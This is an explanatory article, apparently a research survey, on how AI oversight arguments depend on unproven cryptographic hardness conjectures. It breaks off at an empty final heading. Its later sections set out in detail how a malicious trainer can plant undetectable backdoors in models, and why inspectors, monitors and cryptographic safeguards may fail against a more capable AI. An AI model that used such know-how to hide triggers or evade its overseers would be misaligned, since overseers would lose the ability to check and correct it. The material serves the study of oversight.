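# How much AI oversight arguments should rely on unproven hardness conjectures

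## Hardness conjectures and why oversight arguments use them

A hardness conjecture (or hardness assumption) is an unproved claim that no efficient algorithm solves a stated problem, usually on randomly drawn instances. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on such claims. A bank's website can prove its identity to a browser because, as far as anyone knows, no impostor can do the computation needed to fake the proof. Researchers studying how people might oversee AI systems have begun to use the same conjectures for much the same reason.

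Oversight means checking an AI system and its output. The people doing the checking may be less capable than the system, even with help from weaker and more trusted programs, so they cannot count on out-thinking it. A task that is infeasible for everyone, including the system, might still help them, because a code that nobody can break protects its user however clever the user is. But nobody has proved any of the relevant tasks infeasible, so oversight arguments that use them rely on conjectures. People have broken some of these conjectures in the past, and in 2026 AI systems began to weaken others. This raises the question of how much confidence to place in a safety argument that depends on one.

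### Problem size, average cases and one-way functions

Multiplication and factoring are the standard example. The size of the problem, n, is the number of digits. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² one-digit multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Recovering the factors from the product appears to be much harder. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) contrasts multiplying 7 by 13 to get 91 with recovering two 97-digit primes from their product, which took 80 processors five months. (People have since factored longer products of this kind.) Trying every possible divisor would have taken up to about 10⁹⁷ attempts, while 80 processors running for five months perform about 10¹⁸ elementary operations. The people who factored the number evidently used a far better method than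 trying every divisor, and nobody can rule out another improvement on that scale.

Complexity theorists usually call an algorithm "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size n. Because this definition only limits growth, it does not determine how much computation an attack needs at any particular size.

A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. This is not enough for cryptography, because such a problem can still be easy on most inputs. Even if factoring is hard in the worst case, for example, anyone can find a factor of most whole numbers, since two thirds of them are divisible by 2 or 3. The difficult numbers are products of two large random primes of similar length. A problem is hard on average if efficient algorithms fail on a good share of the instances drawn from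 a stated distribution (for cryptography, on almost all of them). Average-case hardness therefore depends on both the problem and how instances are drawn, an idea that lecture notes from MIT trace to Leonid Levin. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Russell Impagliazzo explained that cryptography needs a way of generating instances that guarantees almost all of them are hard.

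A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random outputs, meets that need. Lecture slides from the University of Amsterdam give the formal definition. Someone picks an n-bit input x at random, computes y = f(x) in polynomial time, and hands over y. For every polynomial-time algorithm, including randomised ones, the probability of finding an x′ with f(x′) = y must be negligible, meaning that for every constant c it is below 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. Any input that gives y counts, even if it isn't the original x. Multiplying two random primes of equal length is a candidate, but nobody has proved that it or any other function is one-way.

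Cryptographers usually look for a reduction rather than just conjecturing that a whole scheme is secure. A reduction is a proof that any method of breaking the scheme could be turned into a method of solving the problem assumed hard. A small example shows the idea behind Michael Rabin's cryptosystem. Suppose a box takes square roots modulo 91, meaning that when given a remainder, it finds a number whose square leaves that remainder on division by 91. The user secretly picks 10, squares it to get 100, and gives the box the remainder, 9. Four numbers below 91 have squares that leave 9, namely 3, 10, 81 and 88, and the remainder doesn't reveal which one the user picked, so half the time the box returns 3 or 88. If it returns 3, the difference 10 − 3 = 7 is a factor of 91. If it returns 88, the difference is 78, which shares the factor 13 with 91. The same method works for primes of any length,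 so a fast box of this kind would make factoring fast, and it can't exist if factoring is hard.

This kind of reduction narrows the doubt to a single function but does not remove any of it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), cryptographers can worry about the function at the core of an encryption scheme instead of every aspect of the scheme.

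### Why nobody has a proof

The obstacle is the P versus NP problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. NP contains those whose yes answers have short certificates checkable in polynomial time. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this with delivery routes, where a tour within the distance budget certifies that such a tour exists, however long it took to find. Every problem in P is also in NP, but it was still unknown in early December 2026 whether the two classes are the same.

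If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. Andrews (2011) gives the argument in *Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*. Inverting a function f at y means finding an x such that f(x) = y. Because f is easy to compute, any candidate x can be checked quickly, so this is an NP search problem, and if P = NP an efficient algorithm can solve it. Any proof that a one-way function exists would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Almost every assumption that cryptographers use implies that one-way functions exist, so proving almost any of them would also settle the open question of whether P = NP.

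Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in June 2026 that he did not expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, from people or machines. In Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), he explained why with a deliberately silly algorithm for finding cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all joined to one another. The algorithm computes a list of numbers from the network, called its eigenvalues, and reports a clique of size k if two entries in prime-numbered positions differ by more than 1/k. It does not work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out this and every other polynomial-time procedure, however senseless, and Fortnow sees no viable approach to doing so. One reader objected that the classic proof about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many algorithms at once. Another replied that the halting problem is much easier because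 it involves no time limit.

In the months since, AI systems have proved more than pessimists expected, though P versus NP remains open. In October an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a central NP problem about satisfying logical formulas. It runs in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which is faster than most theorists had thought possible but still far from polynomial. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported the running time in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and the blog posts around it, and also noted that P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's earlier release of hundreds of results, "surely not for lack of trying". Then, on November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built out of additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the Anthropic paper's statement that it leaves P versus NP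 unresolved. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Aaronson by then felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

A proof that P ≠ NP would still not show that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP means that some NP problem is hard in the worst case. Cryptography also requires that randomly drawn instances be hard, and that whoever draws an instance know its solution. Nobody knows how to derive these properties from worst-case hardness in NP. A theorem by Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass, described in Quanta Magazine, shows that one-way functions exist if and only if a version of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints a given string) is hard to compute in a particular average-case sense. This reduces the question to a single problem, but the hardness of that problem is also unproven.

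A proof that P equals NP might also change less than people expect. Fortnow has pointed out that P could equal NP even if most of the hardest NP problems had no practical algorithms, and Knodel (2026) makes the same point about encryption in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*.

### From one-way functions up to obfuscation

Hardness assumptions form a rough ladder. A stronger assumption supports more cryptography, and there are more ways for it to be false.

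The lowest level assumes only that one-way functions exist. Further slides from the University of Amsterdam state that, with a one-way function, people who share an n-bit key can securely encrypt messages whose length is any fixed power of n. Impagliazzo adds that one-way functions also allow digital signatures, pseudorandom numbers, and proofs that someone knows a secret without revealing it. Candidates at this level can be messy, which helps. On his blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green compares designing ordinary shared-key ciphers to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it under cement.

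Public-key encryption also has to let two strangers agree on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. The usual methods need a function with a trapdoor, which is extra information that lets one party reverse the function, and such functions must have a tidy structure. Green counts only a handful of suitable mathematical objects. He thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, even on older schemes such as RSA, which is associated with factoring.

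In practice, someone has to pick a specific problem. The claim that one particular problem is hard is stronger than the claim that some public-key scheme exists, because the chosen problem could turn out to be easy even if another is hard. Two problems besides factoring come up repeatedly in the work on AI.

In the learning with errors (LWE) problem, an attacker tries to find a secret list of n whole numbers, with all arithmetic done modulo some number q. The attacker sees many random lists, each paired with a number made by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of the secret, summing the products, and adding a small random error. With q = 17 and the secret (3, 5), the list (4, 7) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17; after an error of +1, the attacker sees (4, 7) and 14. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret from about n samples. With them, each step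 of the usual elimination combines errors until they are too large to recover the secret. Oded Regev, who introduced the problem in 2005, proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the worst instances of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Few average-case assumptions have this kind of worst-case support. Deployed schemes mostly use variants with extra algebraic structure because they are faster. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that a quantum algorithm published in November 2026 affects these variants, at sizes far larger than anyone uses, but not plain LWE.

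Learning parity with noise (LPN) is learning with errors modulo 2. The secret is a string of n bits, and the noise flips each answer with some probability below one half. Reductions from worst-case problems give much weaker evidence for the hardness of LPN than for that of learning with errors. The kinds of encryption LPN supports also depend on the noise rate. If LPN is hard at a constant noise rate, it yields one-way functions and shared-key encryption. The standard route to public-key encryption needs a noise rate that shrinks as n grows, to about 1/√n.

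Program obfuscation is at the top. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but hides how. Theorists study a form called indistinguishability obfuscation, in which nobody who sees the result can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. With a modest further assumption, it would yield almost every other cryptographic tool. SoylentNews' *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography* recounts how researchers proposed candidates from 2013 onwards and others broke them, so that by 2018 one listener at a talk thought indistinguishability obfuscation did not exist. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built it from several assumptions that cryptographers regard as standard, including a variant of LPN, all of which must hold at once.

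### What would be left: Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper is still the usual guide to what people could do if some of these hardness conjectures were false. He described five possible worlds, one of which must be ours, through a story about Professor Grouse, a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Gauss cannot solve. Grouse is in a position similar to an overseer's, since Gauss is much cleverer than he is.

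In Cryptomania, public-key encryption is possible, so Grouse and a favourite student can agree, by talking aloud in class, on a problem that both can answer and Gauss cannot. If LWE turned out to be easy, the world would still be Cryptomania as long as some other public-key scheme remained secure. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world. He also called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best", because confidence in it came from twenty-odd years of failing to find a good factoring method, and the methods had improved a great deal in that time.

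Minicrypt is the world in which one-way functions exist but every public-key scheme fails. Grouse can still pick x, compute y = f(x), and ask the class for an input that gives y. Signatures are still possible, as are private codes between people who agreed on a short key beforehand, but secure elections over a public channel are not. In July 2026, Green treated Minicrypt as a possibility that nobody can yet rule out.

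Pessiland has no one-way functions, although random problems can still be hard. Grouse can give Gauss problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't produce the answers either. Any procedure for generating a problem along with its solution turns random bits into a problem. Without one-way functions, Gauss can reverse that step, recover the bits and read off the solution. Impagliazzo considered Pessiland the worst of the five worlds because it has no cryptography and few algorithmic gains to make up for it. One of those gains would help anyone supervising a machine, who could efficiently learn the typical behaviour of an unknown algorithm by watching its inputs and outputs.

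In Heuristica, hard instances exist but are hard to find. Grouse might spend a week finding a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve. In Algorithmica, where P = NP or something close to it holds, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse could check. Computers would find a proof in time roughly proportional to its length. No code would be safe, and nobody could tell one person or computer from another by information alone.

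Impagliazzo assumed, for simplicity, that the inhabitants of a world know every algorithm that exists there. An overseer cannot assume this. A fast factoring method doesn't weaken cryptography based on factoring until someone finds it, but if only the supervised system has found it, the system can break cryptography that the overseer still trusts.

### How the conjectures enter arguments about AI

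The arguments take the form "if problem X is hard, no efficient party can do Y", and they appear in four places. People who design safeguards often assume the untrusted AI is a polynomial-time adversary, an attacker whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem size, and so cannot solve hard problems. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a malicious trainer can build a secret trigger into a model that no efficient inspector can detect, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Designers of watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in generated text, want it to be infeasible for anyone without the secret key to produce text that the detector attributes to the key holder. In debate and prover–verifier schemes, a weak checker judges claims made by much stronger systems, which helps only if checking a claim is easier than getting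 a false one accepted.

Hardness helps the overseer in some of these arguments and hurts the overseer in others. If the problem underlying an unforgeable watermark is hard, the overseer is safe from forgers. In the backdoor result, hardness implies that no efficient overseer can detect the backdoor. A fast algorithm for the underlying problem would remove the watermark's guarantee, but it might help an inspector find backdoors.

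The same hardness assumptions that help an overseer can also help a trainer hide a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives a construction that works on any model if the inspector can only query it, and the trainer needs only a digital signature scheme. Signatures require only one-way functions, so they exist in Minicrypt as well as in Cryptomania. Therefore, in any world where an overseer can use signatures to tell genuine messages from forged ones, a trainer can use them to hide this type of backdoor.

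## What limiting the adversary to polynomial time assumes

To prove something about a safeguard against an untrusted AI, designers have to state what the AI can do, and most take their answer from cryptography. A typical example is *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to verify the actions of AI agents as they run. Its attacker may take over the agent's planning component, replay network traffic and try to fabricate the records that a validator later checks. The attacker must run in probabilistic polynomial time, which means polynomial time with the ability to make random choices.

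Under the standard definition, a scheme is secure if every polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible chance of breaking it. This means that for every such adversary A and every constant c, there is a size N such that A succeeds with probability below 1/nᶜ whenever n > N. Here n is the security parameter, often the length of the key. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) compares it to a dial that trades speed for security.

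Theorists chose polynomial time largely because it is convenient. An attacker that calls a polynomial-time procedure a polynomial number of times still runs in polynomial time, and a negligible chance of success multiplied by a polynomial number of attempts is still negligible. If an AI system has a negligible chance of succeeding in one attempt, its chance therefore remains negligible when it runs n³ copies of itself that each make a separate attempt.

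The polynomial-time definition sets no fixed limit on the adversary's computation, and Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal terms match the intuitive ones "only very crudely". They suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit for a determined and well-funded attacker, which is about 2⁷¹ steps if each computer runs a billion steps per second. A polynomial-time attack can take many more steps than this, and an attack that isn't polynomial-time can take far fewer.

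### Attacks that exist and attacks that somebody knows

The definition covers every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. If a hardness conjecture is true, a superintelligent system can't make it false, just as it can't find a largest prime number. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their plan for controlling AI on such facts, arguing that however intelligent an AI is, it "can't do what's provably impossible". This argument holds for the safety proofs they want AI systems to supply with their programs, because a false theorem has no valid proof. But their plan also relies on secure hardware to check cryptographic signatures, and nobody has proved that forging a signature is infeasible.

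Greater intelligence can still change which of the existing attacks somebody knows. Hash functions illustrate how an attack can exist without anyone knowing it. A hash function turns a string of any length into a fingerprint of n bits, which people use, for example, to check that nobody has altered a log. A collision is a pair of different strings with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, because there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits and only 2ⁿ fingerprints. Rogaway (2006) pointed out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that an efficient program that prints a collision must then exist too, since the two strings can be written into the program. But people may be unable to write this program because they don't know the strings.

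No fixed hash function can therefore meet a definition that rules out every efficient algorithm. Rogaway observed that people who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that no efficient algorithm "known to man" finds a collision. *A footnote on collision-resistance* says similarly that, as far as anyone can tell, no human being knows an algorithm for finding collisions in SHA-512, a widely used hash function. The evidence for these claims is that capable people have tried to find collisions and failed. This is a problem for an overseer, because those failures are weaker evidence about what a system better at mathematics than those people could do.

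Theorists usually avoid the problem by defining a large family of hash functions and picking one at random after the attack program is fixed. A short program can't store a collision for every member of the family. Rogaway preferred to keep the single function and change what the theorems assert. A traditional theorem states that if there is an attack on some protocol, then there is an algorithm for finding collisions. This is worthless for a fixed hash function, because the algorithm exists anyway. Rogaway's theorems spell out the reduction, so that anyone who can break the protocol can also produce a collision.

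An explicit reduction is useful even if the underlying conjecture later turns out to be false. In Rogaway's example, forging a signature would give the forger a way to factor huge numbers. If nobody can factor them for a hundred years, the signatures are safe for that long. If the adversary is an AI, though, the safe period ends as soon as the AI finds a factoring method.

Some attacks take so much work to find that their existence hardly matters. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, gave strong evidence that several standard schemes, including the cipher AES-128 and RSA with 3072-bit keys, have attacks that run in considerably fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps usually quoted for them. They added that users have nothing to worry about, because finding these attacks would take far more work than an ordinary 2¹²⁸-step attack. The usual definitions of security leave out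 that work and count only the steps needed to run an attack.

One of Bernstein and Lange's examples makes it easy to calculate the gap between an attack existing and someone finding it. The attacker takes two blocks of AES output, appends a fixed string s, applies the hash function MD5, and looks at the first bit of the result. This distinguishes AES from random data with some success if the bit is 1 slightly more or less often for AES. They estimate that a fraction exp(−δ²/2¹²⁷) of all strings s give a difference of at least about δ/2¹²⁸. For δ = 2⁶⁸, the difference is 2⁻⁶⁰ and the fraction is e⁻⁵¹², or about 2⁻⁷³⁹. A suitable string of 750 bits, short enough to fit on a line or two of this page, therefore almost certainly exists, but finding one by trying strings at random would take about 2⁷³⁹ attempts.

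Intelligence doesn't help much with an attack like this unless there is a shortcut to the right string. A fast factoring method would be different, because it might fit in a few pages and finding it might depend more on insight than on computation. That is the kind of attack an overseer should worry that a more capable system will find. A trained model's weights hold the results of a lot of earlier computation, so they could in principle contain a precomputed attack, but no training run has come anywhere near 2¹²⁸ steps.

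### Growth rates and actual sizes

The standard definition is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as n grows without limit. Concrete security measures how much computation the best attack needs at the values of n used in practice. A concrete claim has the form "no attacker running for at most t steps succeeds with probability above ε", with specific numbers for t and ε.

A polynomial-time attack can be infeasible at a given problem size, while a superpolynomial one can be feasible. Suppose the best known attack on some problem takes 2^(0.1n) steps, which is exponential, and someone then finds a quasi-polynomial attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. Since n equals 2^(log₂ n), the new attack takes 2^((log₂ n)²) steps. The table gives the number of steps for each attack at three sizes, ignoring constant factors and memory, with a polynomial attack of n¹⁰ steps for comparison.

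| Size n | Exponential attack, 2^(0.1n) | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(log₂ n) | Polynomial attack, n¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁶ | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰² | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴¹⁰ | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹²⁰ |

*Universal security*, by Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, converts such numbers into amounts of energy. The paper calculates how much water could have been boiled with the electricity that a record factoring computation used in 2009. On that basis, breaking a 65-bit cipher takes enough energy to boil an Olympic swimming pool, breaking a 90-bit cipher takes enough to boil Lake Geneva, and breaking a 114-bit cipher takes enough to boil all the water on Earth. Breaking a 140-bit cipher would take the Sun's entire output for a year. Computers have become more efficient since then, but even a thousandfold improvement shifts the scale by only ten bits.

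At n = 256 the new attack is useless because the old one takes far fewer steps. The old attack takes 2²⁶ steps, or about 67 million, which a laptop can do in about a second. The two attacks take the same number of steps near n = 990. At n = 4,096 the new attack takes fewer steps by a factor of about 2²⁶⁶, but on the energy scale of Lenstra and colleagues it would still use as much energy as the Sun puts out in 16 years.

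A designer who wanted attacks to take 2¹²⁸ steps would have chosen n = 1,280 before the discovery. Afterwards the designer would need n to be about 2,550, or about 7,100 if someone also found the polynomial attack. So an asymptotic break may not affect small sizes, and the remedy may be no worse than a longer key. Large safety margins are harder to keep, since making the polynomial attack take 2²⁵⁶ steps would require n to be about 51 million. The November 2026 quantum attack on structured lattices is a real example of a break that doesn't affect small sizes. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the standard schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, which are far too small for the attack to work.

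Asymptotic hardness guarantees nothing at a fixed size. The N in the definition can be different for each attacker, and below N the attacker may always succeed. For example, a success probability of 2^(100−n) is negligible, yet at n = 100 it equals 1. If someone improves an attack from 2^(0.2n) steps to 2^(0.1n), the problem may well remain exponentially hard, but solving it at n = 1,024 takes about 2¹⁰² steps instead of 2²⁰⁵.

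The worst-case support that Regev's theorem gives to learning with errors has the same limitation. According to the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), nobody has a proof of this kind for dimensions as small as those in use. ML-KEM, the American standard for agreeing on keys, uses dimensions of at most 1,024. In 2023, Joel Gärtner wrote out a complete proof and tried to minimize the dimension, but it was still well above 10,000.

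Even when a hardness conjecture implies that overseers cannot efficiently detect a hidden feature of a model, detection can still be feasible in practice. If detection takes 2^(0.1n) steps, no polynomial-time inspector can do it for large n, but an inspector can do the computation at n = 256. To know whether a conditional impossibility result applies to a real model, one has to know what n is for that model.

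### Four ways the premise can fail

An oversight argument that assumes a polynomial-time adversary can fail in four ways, and each has its own remedy.

The conjecture may be false. In 2009 Craig Gentry introduced a system for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, based on a family of structured lattices. The cr.yp.to blog recounts how a series of papers led to a polynomial-time quantum attack on the system with its standard choice of structure. The attack's running time depends on a conjecture in number theory for which there is overwhelming evidence. Anyone relying on that system to resist quantum computers would have to replace it.

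Even if the conjecture is true, the scheme may be weak at the size people use. A 2010 paper proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking them would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. The cr.yp.to blog reports that many papers, rather than a single discovery, each removed a few bits from this estimate, and the real figure is now far below 2¹⁵⁰. Designers responded by moving to much larger dimensions. This is a reasonable remedy if they notice the weakness in time, but messages recorded under the old keys stay exposed.

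The adversary may have resources that the model leaves out. A large enough quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time even if no ordinary computer can. An attacker may also work out a secret key by measuring how long a program takes to run. The reference software for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, and the cr.yp.to blog notes that most other Kyber libraries have also had to issue patches. An attacker who steals the key this way doesn't need to solve the underlying lattice problem, which is why *Proof of Execution* lists an uncompromised signing key as a separate assumption from the unforgeability of signatures. Such attacks matter more for AI oversight than for most uses of cryptography, because the supervised system may run on, or write code for, the machines that hold the keys.

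Finally, the instances in use may not come from the distribution that the conjecture covers. Suppose two devices with faulty random number generators choose the same prime, so that their public numbers are 91 = 7 × 13 and 119 = 7 × 17. Anyone can find the common factor by repeated subtraction. Taking 91 from 119 leaves 28, and taking 28 from 91 three times leaves 7, which divides both public numbers. The method is just as easy for primes with hundreds of digits, even if factoring random products is hard. An AI that chooses the instance could deliberately pick an easy one. The same mismatch can help an inspector, because a hidden flaw that arises in ordinary training need not resemble the specially constructed flaws that a theorem proves undetectable.

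A scheme can fail in more than one of these ways at once. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines codes proposed for watermarking AI output. It shows that they are much less secure at practical sizes than their designers had claimed, and that key generation sometimes produces weak keys.

### Physical limits on the adversary

An AI runs on physical hardware with finite energy and time, so it is a bounded adversary whatever anyone assumes. The assumptions behind limiting it to polynomial time might therefore seem not to matter much.

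Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, come close to this position. They propose an external module that checks every command an AI sends to a critical system, such as a car, and they rely on cryptography to stop the AI from tampering with the module. They argue that cryptographic guarantees hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level", provided the hardness assumptions are valid and nobody leaks the keys. They conclude that even an infinitely intelligent AI could only try every key in turn, which they calculate would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years for a 256-bit key if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor.

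The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Factoring is one of the problems listed as hard, and known methods for it are already far faster than exhaustive search. Lenstra and colleagues estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take about 2¹⁰⁶ steps, whereas trying every divisor would take up to about 2¹⁰²⁴. An AI that found an even faster method could use it without additional hardware.

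Physics caps the number of steps the AI can take, which also differs from limiting it to polynomial time. Polynomial time describes how an algorithm's number of steps grows with n, and a single machine attacking a single key has no growth rate. At n = 256 in the table, a cap of 2⁴⁰ steps is ample for the exponential attack and far too low for the polynomial one.

Limiting the AI's computation is still useful. An AI that secretly performed 2¹¹⁴ steps would use enough electricity for somebody to notice, and an overseer can tighten the limit by restricting the AI's hardware or by using secrets that expire within minutes. But the safeguard holds only if every attack the AI can find needs more computation than the limit allows. Physics doesn't set a useful minimum on how much computation an attack needs, so the overseer has to get one from a hardness conjecture that covers the actual key size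 and any attack the AI is able to discover.

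## Undetectable backdoors and the limits of inspecting a model

Hardness can be an obstacle to inspecting a trained model for safety. Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy by testing it on past applications. It is much harder to check that the company hasn't planted a backdoor, which would let a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, turn any refusal into an approval. The company could then sell such changes to applicants. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, where they prove that under certain hardness conjectures the bank may have no efficient way to detect the backdoor.

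"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as a pair of procedures. The first trains a model and outputs a secret key. The second uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. A backdoor is undetectable, relative to an honest training method, if no polynomial-time test can distinguish backdoored models from models trained by that method with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. For black-box undetectability, the tester may only submit inputs and look at the answers. For white-box undetectability, the tester also gets the complete description of the model, including every weight.

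For a backdoor to be undetectable, tests such as measuring the model's accuracy must fail to reveal it. The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as one without a backdoor, and inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

### What the 2022 theorems assume

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. Its backdoor uses digital signatures, which people make with a private key and check with a public one. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Anyone who found an input on which the two models differ, without having the private key, would therefore have forged a signature. Testing the model on more inputs doesn't help find such a difference, however the tester chooses them. Watching someone else use the backdoor doesn't help in finding new inputs that trigger it,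 because old signatures don't help in forging new ones.

An inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check, since the construction makes no attempt to disguise it, but still can't find an input that sets off the backdoor. The construction also needs inputs with room for a signature, which means more than n + 1 bits if signatures are n bits long. An image or a long document has plenty of room, but a loan form with 40 bits of adjustable detail could not carry a signature long enough to resist forgery.

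White-box undetectability needs particular training methods and stronger assumptions. One such method is random Fourier features. It passes each input through a wide layer of cosine functions with randomly drawn weights and trains only the final layer, which adds up the results. The malicious company runs this method correctly on the bank's own data and cheats only when drawing the random weights, by hiding a pattern in them. The bank could therefore receive a backdoored model even if the company proved that it had run the right algorithm on the right data, unless it also proved that the weights were drawn at random.

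Hiding the pattern relies on continuous learning with errors, a version of LWE that uses real numbers instead of whole numbers. The solver sees a list of random points, each paired with a number between 0 and 1, and has to decide whether those numbers are also random or depend on a secret direction. For example, if the secret direction is (0.6, 0.8), the scale is 2 and the point is (2.1, 0.7), multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 1.26 + 0.56 = 1.82. Doubling this gives 3.64, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.64. After an error of 0.01 is added, the solver sees (2.1, 0.7) paired with 0.65. In two dimensions the solver could try many directions, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the dimension. The assumption that this problem is hard has the same kind of worst-case support as the assumption that ordinary LWE is hard.

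The paper has a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. In the sparse version, the task is to decide whether otherwise random points vary somewhat more along one direction that involves only a few coordinates. This problem is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph (points with some pairs joined at random) from one in which somebody has also joined every pair in a fairly large group of points. Nobody has derived this conjecture from the hardness of a worst-case problem.

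Each white-box proof turns a detector into a method for solving the hard problem. Suppose a test flags 60% of networks with the cosine backdoor and 40% of clean ones. To find out whether a batch of samples depends on a secret direction, someone can train a network with the batch as its random weights, then run the test on the network. The network is clean if the samples are purely random and backdoored if they depend on a secret direction. The test is therefore right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 fresh batches is right about 98% of the time. This argument rules out every efficient detector as long as continuous LWE is hard. If someone finds a fast algorithm for continuous LWE, inspectors can use it to detect the backdoor.

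A backdoor can be undetectable and still give the trainer no power over the model that a capable outsider lacks. With the cosine backdoor, the trainer alters an input by adding the key to it, so anyone who sees the input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic weakness, which it credits to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone who has never seen the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than those made with it.

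### Deeper networks

The white-box theorems of 2022 apply to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random and never trained. In practice, training changes all of the initial random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why this makes the proofs hard to extend. Proving that a backdoored model can't be told apart from an honestly trained one requires knowing how the weights of honestly trained models are distributed, and nobody has a formula for that distribution in pre-trained models. In all of these constructions, someone deliberately chooses the random weights or writes part of the model, so the theorems don't imply that ordinary training would produce such a backdoor by accident.

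Indistinguishability obfuscation would allow white-box undetectable backdoors in a much broader class of networks, including language models, but known obfuscators are far too inefficient to use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this theorem requires the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits too. An inspector who found an obfuscated circuit in an ordinary language model would therefore have good reason to be suspicious, whatever the circuit did. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier construction for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, in which no polynomial-time adversary can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. That construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might learn that the model contains something hidden without being able to trigger it.

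Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that a backdoor can be hidden in certain deep networks without relying on any hardness conjecture. These networks have a fixed random first layer that compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n. The trainer can train the later layers freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range, like pixel values. In contrast to the loan example, the backdoor's holder can change any input substantially while barely changing the output, so the model treats two quite different images as nearly the same.

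Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. Ignoring logarithmic factors, even a test with unlimited computing power can flag backdoored networks at most about √(100/10,000) = 0.1, or ten percentage points, more often than clean ones. An inspector with a single model would therefore learn very little. The advantage is still large by the standards of cryptography, which require it to be negligible. An efficient test comes close to this limit, so an inspector with hundreds of models from one trainer might accumulate enough evidence to catch a trainer who backdoored all of them.

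This theorem uses lattice assumptions only to show that nobody else can find such pairs of inputs. If the assumptions failed, outsiders could exploit the model too, but inspectors would be no better at telling backdoored networks from clean ones, because clean networks of this kind already contain such pairs. The main difference is that the malicious trainer knows one of them, and inspectors can't tell that from the weights.

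### Defending without detecting

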